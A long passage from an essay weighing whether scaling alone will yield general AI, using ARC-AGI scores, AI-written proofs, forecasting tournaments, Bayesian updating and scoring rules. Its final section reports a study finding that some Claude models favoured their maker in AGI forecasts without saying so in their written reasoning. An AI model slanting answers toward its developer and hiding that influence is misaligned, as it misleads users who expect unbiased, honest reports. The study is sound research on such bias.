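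Other results show that scale is neither enough for these puzzles nor always necessary. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without reasoning first. It describes reasoning as the key innovation, which counts against the strict reading of "scaling alone". Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters, designed for the puzzles and trained on one graphics processor. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so a high score on one version can come from knowing the format well.

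ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it doesn't call Astra AGI. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### The proofs of 2026

Open problems in mathematics avoid some of the difficulties with tests. Nobody has a solution, so the training data can't contain one, and a computer can often check the proof.

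In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said on the podcast Epoch After Hours that models could solve problems about as hard as a contest question that a strong student might solve in a couple of hours. He thought they might settle "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, meaning ones that someone had at least stated in print. An OpenAI model went well beyond that in May.

An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In the best arrangements then known, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as n^(1+c), for some fixed c above zero. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI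 used a general-purpose reasoning model, not one designed for mathematics. OpenAI also published comments from mathematicians on how the model reached its result. Aaronson (2026) notes that they could follow this in the model's written reasoning.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is a stronger case. It concerns puzzles with many unknowns and many rules. Each rule connects two unknowns, and for any value of the first it allows exactly one value of the second. If some solution obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each possible value for one unknown, because the rules then determine the values of all the unknowns connected to it. But if the best solution breaks 1% of the rules, a chain of deductions can go wrong at any step. The conjecture is that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard even to tell such a puzzle from one in which every solution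 breaks at least 99% of the rules. A fast method for telling them apart would then give fast methods for a huge class of other problems.

The conjecture matters because it implies that the standard approximate methods for many optimisation problems are the best possible, unless all NP-hard problems turn out to be easy. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October, with a version for the proof checker Lean. In his post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, said the proof uses a completely new construction. He adds, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *New Math from OpenAI*, that she has worked towards a proof for as long as they have known each other.

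This is about as strong as evidence of novelty from a single proof can be, because someone who has tried for years to prove a conjecture knows the existing constructions and would probably recognise a rearrangement of them. It is therefore hard to argue that models can only repeat or recombine known techniques, at least in mathematics. But the evidence is still one person's judgement, and a construction can be new to specialists while being made of familiar parts.

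The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is more famous but is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because Levent Alpoge worked on it with Claude. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof's Lean code was still 300,000 lines long after being shortened, or 76,000 in its most compressed form, and that leading mathematicians were only starting to understand the argument.

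### What the proofs show about scale

OpenAI has said more about how it used its models than about how it trained them. For the October results, one unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' worth of compute for each solution it found. According to Mowshowitz, the prompt included an instruction to give a full solution even if the problem was open. In most cases, then, people gave the model the problem and some encouragement, but no mathematical ideas.

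Training on expert data could also explain some of the October results. Litt told Epoch AI early in 2026 that models were better in fields such as optimisation, where he believed experts at OpenAI had produced a lot of training data, and not very good at number theory or algebraic geometry. The October results included major advances in both of the weaker fields. Either the models' ability had spread to fields with less special training, or OpenAI had paid for expert data in those fields too. Only the first would be strong evidence that training generalises. OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell which it was.

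Events in August count against another possible explanation, an unpublished breakthrough in method. OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems, including whether non-sofic groups exist (groups that finite rearrangements can't approximate). Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. Knowing that a proof exists is a useful hint, but at least some of the ability was already in released models, and nobody had asked them to use it.

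The proofs therefore support the broad reading of "scaling alone" much more than the strict one. The models used very long chains of reasoning, which rely on reinforcement learning and inference compute. No result shows that a larger pretrained model could have found the proofs without these two things.

### Work that is hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. One explanation, from *ARC-AGI-3*, is that developers can automate a field if the model knows enough about it and gets exact feedback on whether its answers are right. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions, but managing a team or editing an essay doesn't meet the second, because a good answer depends on judgement and the results may take months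 to appear.

Scaled models begin to have difficulty in physics. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to build a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed. Such a theory has to agree with experiments as well as with itself, and no program can check that. Models have similar trouble with everyday work. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, and mostly uses the older Claude Opus 5.5 instead. Epoch AI's staff found that the leading models fell short on tasks from their own jobs.

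AI handles some kinds of mathematics much better than others. Grant Sanderson told Patel that AI would have won gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad if the contest had happened to include more geometry, which a program could solve by brute force in 19 seconds. The contest instead had two combinatorics problems, which are more playful and harder to train for. Sanderson also doubted that progress in research mathematics would carry over to office work. An editor rarely needs to find hidden links between fields, so a model that is brilliant at finding them may still be a poor editor.

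Forecasting is a partial counterexample. Forecasters must weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence about politics, business and science, and no program can check a forecast when it is made. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) gives a separate comparison on questions from May to August, in which a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the spring of 2025.

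The gap closed quickly, which suggests that messy evidence is not in itself an obstacle. But every forecasting question eventually has a clear answer, and developers can train on thousands of old questions with known answers. Forecasting therefore shows that AI can exercise judgement when feedback is late, but not that it can do so when people never agree on the right answer.

### Sample efficiency and learning after release

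ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest recent measurement of sample efficiency. Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even in games it solved.

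The measurement counts only moves, not how long the model thinks between them or any practice on similar games during training. The figures for Astra also use a human standard that is easier to beat than the original, the median of the players who finished each level. At the launch, ARC Prize compared AI with the second-best of ten first-time players.

Sutskever's complaint that machines need far more driving practice than people is about building a skill from very little, which takes far more data than adapting skills a model already has. Astra's result is evidence only about adapting. Adapting may be enough for general AI in jobs that resemble something in the training data, but it would not be enough to acquire the knowledge that people pick up at work and never write down.

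There are fewer measurements of continual learning. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the 2025 test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it kept its earlier reasoning, which shows how much a model can learn within a single session without any change to its parameters. A team led by Alexis Fox developed this approach further and won the Foundation's 2026 prize for the best paper. According to Faisal, their method gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done, which it searches with code.

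Some contest entries do change the parameters. In test-time training, a program briefly trains the network on a puzzle's examples before the network answers. According to ARC Prize (2024), this technique accounted for much of the progress in the 2024 contest, when the record on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%. The network is learning after release, but what it learns has to work only for one small puzzle.

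These results make it more plausible that notes, long contexts and brief retraining could replace some of what Sutton thinks is missing. But each game in ARC-AGI-3 is meant to take a person no more than about 20 minutes. None of the tests above measures whether a model can keep learning for months, as an employee must, without losing older skills and often without knowing at the time which details will matter.

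### The record of failed predictions

Defenders of scaling often point out that people have been wrong about what language models would never do. The table includes three predictions of limits and one overly optimistic expectation.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | GPT-4 answered this correctly in 2023 |
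| Litt, January 2026: models might settle "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year | A model disproved a famous conjecture in May |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026: AI would need many more moves than people to solve new games | Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels in September |
| Patel, about 2023: an AI that could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad might be general AI | Models reached gold standard, but general AI did not follow |

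Simple extrapolation has sometimes done better than expert judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from GPT-5.5's 0.43% about three months earlier. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto extrapolated from these scores and guessed that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year, and they did so in less than two months.

The record of failed predictions is good evidence against confident claims that a particular task is out of reach, but much weaker evidence that no task is. A prediction that AI will never do something can be settled only by being proved wrong. LeCun's broader claim, that a model trained only on text won't reach the human level, hasn't been disproved, so it isn't on any list of failures. Famous examples of what models can't do also soon enter their training data, which makes those limits likely to be among the first to disappear.

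Announcements of new results are selective too. When OpenAI published the ten solutions in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many. The October release was more informative, reporting solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. Some of the other 91% may need a kind of thinking the model lacks, or they may all just need more than a few hours.

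At least one prediction of a limit has also held up. Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to be hard for models that rely on what they memorised in training, and in seven years larger pretraining runs alone have not been enough to solve it. Models succeeded only after developers trained them to reason before answering. The sceptics were right about that test if scaling means only larger pretraining runs, but if it also includes training models to reason, they were proved wrong after about five years.

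## How each side should update, and how forecasts are scored

People on both sides of the dispute have seen the same ARC-AGI-3 scores and AI-written proofs, and many still disagree about scaling. They could all be reasoning well, because how much a result should change someone's mind depends on the probability they started with and on how likely the result was under each view.

### Updating in odds

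The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25 and 80% is odds of 4. In odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 correspond to a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

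Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that scaling is enough for general AI on the broad reading, and an optimist gives 80%. Researchers then publish a result that is three times as likely if scaling is enough as if it isn't.

| | Sceptic | Optimist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 20% (odds 0.25) | 80% (odds 4) | 60 points |
| After it, if both use a ratio of 3 | 43% (odds 0.75) | 92% (odds 12) | 49 points |
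| After it, if the sceptic uses a ratio of 1 | 20% (odds 0.25) | 92% (odds 12) | 72 points |
| After three independent results, if both use a ratio of 3 each time | 87% (odds 6.75) | 99% (odds 108) | 12 points |

If both accept the ratio of 3, they move closer together, and a few more results like it would bring them close to agreement. If the sceptic thinks the result was just as likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the sceptic has no reason to move. The two are then further apart than before, even though both applied the rule correctly, because they disagree about what each view predicts.

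LeCun expects language models to do well at mathematics because it is unusually predictable, so for him a language model's proof of a famous conjecture has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Someone who thought models could only rearrange known techniques should change their view a lot. But after seeing a result, it is easy to decide that one's own view had predicted it, and others can check this only if the prediction was written down beforehand.

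Writing down likelihood ratios also exposes two common errors. The first is updating only on results that support one's view. If a result would raise the probability, its absence has to lower it, at least a little. The second is counting the same evidence several times. When one model solves ten open problems, the solutions aren't ten independent results with a ratio of 3 each, because whatever made the first solution possible also made the others more likely.

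### RAND's $10 billion test

To test whether scaling is enough, Sarma and colleagues propose checking if models from training runs costing $10 billion or more do better at unfamiliar reasoning and long tasks. The test measures the right abilities, but it has several weaknesses.

Price is a poor measure of scale, because a dollar buys more computation each year. GPT-6 Astra's run cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion, so a $10 billion run would cost 10 to 20 times as much. If the cost of the largest run tripled every year, the test would be two to three years away.

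Developers will have changed their methods by then, so a better model would show that progress had continued but not that scale was the cause. Training several smaller models with the same recipe would show whether scores rise with size.

The test also needs a pass mark and a set of secret tasks. Without them, both sides could say the result of a $10 billion training run supports their view. Models went from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months, and people still disagree about whether they were reasoning through unfamiliar problems.

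A failure to reach general AI would be only weak evidence against scaling. If the run used 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 20 times Astra's compute, it would cover only 14% of the range over which Sevilla spread the compute threshold. Someone who shares his distribution expects such a run to fall short, and should hardly change their forecast when it does. A model that was barely better than its predecessor would be stronger evidence, because few defenders of scaling expect that.

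Sarma and colleagues also suggest triggers for rethinking long timelines, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are concrete and easy to recognise, but they are signs that general AI may be close, whatever the route.

### Six predictions

The table lists six things that could happen by the end of 2028. The percentages illustrate how to write such predictions down and are not estimates from any study. The ratios are calculated from these percentages. "Enough" refers to the broad reading.

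| Observation | If scaling is enough | If a new idea is needed | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss keeps falling about as scaling laws predict | 90%, as it has for years | 80%, since most sceptics doubt where the curve leads, not the curve | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| With the recipe held fixed, larger models do clearly better on secret tasks of a new kind | 60%, because scale teaches general procedures | 30%, because most gains come from practice on similar tasks | 2 | 0.6 |
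| In blind comparisons, experts rate AI's editing and management decisions as highly as professionals' | 60%, because skills spread from work that a program can check | 20%, because training needs a reliable grader | 3 | 0.5 |
| An AI learns an unfamiliar office job over six months using only notes, long contexts and regular retraining | 50%, because these can replace continual learning | 10%, because they can't | 5 | 0.6 |
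| A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP gives a model barely better at unfamiliar tasks than its predecessor | 15%, because it would break a long record | 45%, because gains should run out at some point | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| A design like LeCun's or Sutton's matches the best language models at office work with a tenth of the compute | 5%, because little money or talent would leave language models | 20%, because people are looking for the idea | 0.25 | 1.2 |

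Another year of pretraining loss falling on trend would hardly change either side's forecast, but a break in the trend would. An AI learning an office job has the highest likelihood ratio because Sutton, Sutskever and Hassabis all name learning on the job as something that may be missing. If an AI did this, the sceptic's probability would rise from 20% to 56% and the optimist's from 80% to 95%. If none did, the sceptic's would fall to 12% and the optimist's to 69%.

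That prediction has to specify the method, because an AI that learned the job through a completely new way of updating its parameters would be evidence for the sceptics, even though news reports might describe both events the same way. The last prediction has a ratio of 0.25 rather than close to zero because a successful alternative would show that another route was quicker, but larger language models might still have succeeded later.

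The rows can't all be multiplied together. The second and fifth, for instance, measure nearly the same thing.

A sceptic may think the table is too pessimistic about what AI could do if a new idea is needed, and raise the chance of good AI editing in that case to 50%. The ratio for that row would then be 60/50, or 1.2, and the sceptic could no longer cite bad AI editing as strong evidence against scaling.

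### Scoring a forecast

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they really believe, because doing so gets them their best expected score. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that an AI will learn the office job. The table shows the score they should expect for different stated probabilities, both when the gap between the stated probability and the outcome is squared and when it is not.

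| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect the best Brier score by reporting 70%. If the score used the absolute error instead of squaring it, the forecaster would do best by reporting 100%. Public debate about AI often encourages the same overconfidence, since forecasters gain more from bold predictions that come true than they lose from those that don't.

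The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises extreme confidence in the wrong outcome much more heavily. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it one chance in 1,000 loses about 10 bits, one who gave it 50% loses 1 bit, and one who gave it 0% loses infinitely many. The score is also directly linked to Bayes' rule. If an event happens and one forecaster gave it twice the probability that another did, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of the first, and their scores differ by exactly one bit.

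Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had given a 7% chance that, by December 2027, AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. AI solved one in September 2026, so his Brier score for that forecast was 0.93², or 0.86. He would have scored 0.25 by answering 50%.

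One bad score proves little, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 7% chance should still happen 7% of the time. Scores become meaningful over dozens of questions, but the arrival of general AI is a single event, so evaluators can only score people on nearer questions and hope that their accuracy carries over. Even a large set of questions may not help much. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions in ForecastBench, a test for AI forecasters, have been settled, mostly those with the shortest time horizons. ForecastBench reports a rescaled Brier score on which always guessing 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%.

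### Choosing questions that matter

Conditional questions ask for the probability of one event if another happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend them for governments, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular decision would change that probability. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that used such questions, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) predicted how much AI progress would accelerate if models achieved certain results.

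For scaling, a natural conditional question is how likely general AI is by 2035 if some company completes a $10 billion training run by 2029. Companies will pay for such a run only if earlier models did well, so the answer would partly reflect that scaling was already working, as well as any effect of the run itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the same problem with an election, after which the economy might do badly because a weak economy helped the winning party win, not because of its policies. To estimate the effect of the run itself, forecasters would have to hold fixed how good the earlier models were.

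Forecasters also have limited time, so they need to know which questions are worth asking. The Forecasting Research Institute has worked on choosing them by how much the answers would shift the larger forecast. For a person with probability p that scaling is enough, the average shift is:

expected shift = 2 × p × (1 − p) × |a − b|

Here a is the chance of the observation if scaling is enough, and b is its chance if it isn't. Someone at 50% should expect to move 20 percentage points on learning whether an AI could learn the office job, but only 5 points on learning whether pretraining loss stayed on trend. The expected shift can be small even when the likelihood ratio is high. An event with a 3% chance if scaling is enough and a 0.3% chance otherwise has a ratio of 10, but it will almost certainly not happen, so the expected shift is only 1.4 points.

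The formula also shows why people who are nearly certain find most questions uninteresting. Someone at 99% would move by less than one percentage point on average after learning about the office job.

### What organised disagreement has achieved

The largest attempt to settle disagreements about AI by argument was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. As Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for reasons that persuaded others. After months of discussion, the two groups were still far apart. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%.

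Early results haven't shown whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did equally well overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. These questions covered nuclear weapons, climate and pandemics as well as AI, so the groups may still have differed in accuracy on AI. It is also unclear what accuracy over three years implies about longer forecasts, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves that question open until the 2030 questions are settled.

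The tournament's result is discouraging for anyone who hopes the two sides will reach agreement through discussion, although its questions didn't cover whether scaling is enough. The participants had time, incentives and access to one another's reasons, but they mostly lacked new evidence whose meaning they had agreed on beforehand.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead questions the same people repeatedly as events unfold. The institute says it surveys over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month for three years. In its first report, experts disagreed widely on whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most confident quarter gave a probability of at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave at most 30%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation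 in experts' forecasts to differences between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty, so a lot of doubt would have remained even if they had all agreed.

The problem was solved in September 2026. That result favours an expert who gave it an 81% chance over one who gave it 30%, by a likelihood ratio of at least 2.7, which is as strong as the evidence in the worked case above. But a solution in 2039 would have given the same ratio, so the wording lost most of the information in how early the solution came.

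LEAP's latest results on general AI come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these medians, which is only a rough guide, gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. To count as AGI, the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

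The institute also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, average expected level | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters, average expected level | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Gap between them | 0.36 | 0.17 |

About half of the gap closed in nine months, mostly because superforecasters raised their forecasts. Events seem to have narrowed the disagreement more than the tournament's arguments had, though the two exercises asked about different things. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% ended within one level of their first answer. That could still be quite a large change of mind, since one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture.

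One weakness of LEAP is that panelists have to predict what the panel will think, because nobody can directly measure whether AGI exists. A forecaster who is sure AGI will arrive in 2035 but expects the panel to argue about it for a decade should answer 2045. According to the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a critic showed that LEAP's first report had misinterpreted one such question, and the institute revised it. LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June, moved on to risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that many of the wave's questions specified how fast AI would progress, which separates disagreements about speed from disagreements about danger.

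Panelists have mostly been too slow about near-term abilities. In the eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd found the same pattern on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a bolder forecast than most of the panel's, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize standard was about 2054.

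By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Other records are less one-sided. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks loud public predictions, and by September it had counted one success among five settled forecasts. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Tracking loud predictions favours exaggeration, just as Todd's choice of fast-moving benchmarks favours underestimates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

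Forecasters should correct for these underestimates, but selectively. Todd notes that he and most others were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP so far. The underestimates are concentrated in tests and mathematics, where a computer can usually check the answers. Astral Codex Ten points out that they may also amount to one mistake rather than many, because all AI abilities tend to advance together. Forecasts that were too slow also aren't direct evidence about scaling, since the survey questions didn't cover how developers would make the progress.

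### Two bets

At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks for AI to do by the end of 2027. These include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting written proofs into a form a computer can check. Three are much harder: producing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel Prize. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

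Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning, p, satisfies p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000, so p is 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus should accept if he thinks Brundage's chance is anywhere below that, so his taking the bet is very weak evidence of what he believes. Brundage's taking it is stronger evidence, but the sums are small and go to charity, and he may have wanted to make a point.

The bet is still open, with almost thirteen months left. AI has recently done very well at unfamiliar games and at writing computer-checked proofs. But even if it manages all seven of the easier tasks, Brundage also needs it to manage one of the three that require prize-winning work. A panel of judges will have to decide what counts, and even a famous mathematical proof may not meet the standard, because the prize it is named after has no mathematics category.

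The other bet, now settled, was on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected fairly gradual progress, put the probability below 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden jumps, put it above 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which AI Forecast Ledger records as gold-medal standard.

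Yudkowsky won, but he had given the outcome only about twice the probability that Christiano had, which amounts to one bit of evidence. Someone who had considered the two men's views equally credible should now give Yudkowsky's about 67%. Christiano also wrote in advance that an AI gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds from one-third to two-thirds. This was the most useful part of the bet, because anyone can now check whether he made that update.

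Neither bet can show whether scaling is enough. Marcus and Brundage will judge what AI can do, regardless of how developers built it. If the winning system relies on code interpreters and proof checkers, Brundage could win the money and Marcus could still say the result vindicated symbolic methods. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the speed and smoothness of progress, and a new idea could have produced the gold medal as easily as a larger model. The medal didn't test generality either. Patel recalled in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson had correctly predicted years earlier that it would be just one more benchmark.

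A better bet on scaling would use the categories from the model question, or it would be narrower and compare models that two developers train with the same recipe at different sizes.

### Patel's changes of mind

Dwarkesh Patel has published probabilities and reasons since 2023, so he is a good case for checking updates against evidence. However, his forecasts have not all been about the same thing.

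| When | Forecast | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 70% | AGI by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware |
| 2025 | 60% | AGI by 2040, by any route |
| October 2026 | A couple of years away | Systems that match people in all cognitive domains |
| November 2026 | By 2030 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field |

The 70% comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will scaling work?*, which Patel wrote as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. He gave the other 30% to the sceptic's view that language models and anything like them would fail. The two options leave out some possibilities, such as scaling that succeeds in 2045 or a new idea that succeeds in 2035, but his reasons were unusually clear. The sceptic estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than existed, and argued that nobody had shown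 reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities. The believer replied that once a model gets the right answer even once in a hundred tries, developers can reward those successes and build on them. Patel agreed that if synthetic data and self-play (learning from a model's own attempts) didn't work, language models had very poor prospects.

They did work, at least for mathematics and code. The sceptic had also cited SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, on which GPT-4 scored 1.7% and later models scored far higher. By Patel's own standard, his probability should have risen. Yet in 2025, according to the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. That figure covers every route to AGI, so his probability for scaling can't have been higher.

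The fall from 70% to 60% cuts the odds from 2.33 to 1.5, a ratio of 0.64. If the success of reinforcement learning should have doubled the odds in favour of scaling, something else must have cut them by about two thirds. Patel's main worry by then was continual learning. In February 2026 he asked Amodei whether reinforcement learning was meant to teach models particular skills or to teach them how to learn. Zvi called Patel "remarkably obsessed" with continual learning.

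The worry was reasonable, because models that scored very well on tests were still hard to use as employees. But models were already unable to learn on the job in 2023, and his essay that year mentioned this only briefly, in an appendix on why a model needs to see an idea so many times before absorbing it. So he was reacting more to a problem he had underrated than to new evidence. That is a good reason to lower a probability, though it suggests that 70% was too high from the start.

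The change in the other direction was much larger. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In a video essay of 13 November 2026, quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, he said AI as good as the best people at AI research was a couple of years away and "possibly only a couple of months away". He also predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. He gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change.

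The essay made the change public, but Patel had reached much the same view by mid-October. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes him telling the economist Tyler Cowen that systems matching people across all cognitive domains were a couple of years away. He also described an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months, based on information the employee couldn't share. Such private evidence can justify Patel's own update, but outsiders should discount it because they can't check it, and because people at AI companies who expect slow progress are less likely to tell a podcaster so.

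The AI-written proofs justify a good part of the change. Like mathematics, AI research has many results that a computer can measure, so rapid progress in mathematics is a good reason to expect it in AI research. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also supports the change. OpenAI published the fall in pretraining loss later in November, so it can't have been one of his reasons unless he knew of it privately.

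The step from AI research to every field by 2030 has weaker support. In his interview with Sanderson, Patel himself asked whether AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem and still be unable to do many jobs. Nothing published between then and November ruled this out. The forecast depends on AI researchers finding whatever is missing, which may include continual learning.

For that reason, his reversal on dates isn't necessarily a reversal on scaling. If he were asked the 2023 question again, and "algorithmic progress" could include anything that AI systems invent, he would presumably answer well above 70%. On the broad reading, his answer could be lower.

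### Forecasts from language models

When people are this divided, an AI forecast is another option. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But in Wilson's comparison from summer 2026, people still took the top four individual places.

Questions about scaling are often conditional, and when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on simple ones. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. In early summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Experts at the institute said that telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the model then raises every estimate about AI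 without working out what that assumption implies.

Another problem, specific to forecasts about AI, is that a model asked for one may favor the company that made it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether a model's preferences affect its answers when the user wants an unbiased one. In one experiment they showed models a post by Marcus arguing that language models are not the road to AGI, and asked for the probability that any company would reach AGI with language models. They changed only the name of the company tagged at the end of the post, which should make no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the post tagged Anthropic, the company that makes them. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The models' written reasoning mostly did not mention the influence.

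Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases they found as small, and they developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies. Based on this experiment, a forecaster could take the easy precaution of asking the question several times with different company names, or with none, and comparing the answers. This would reveal a preference for one company but not a preference for language models in general, because that would raise every answer equally.

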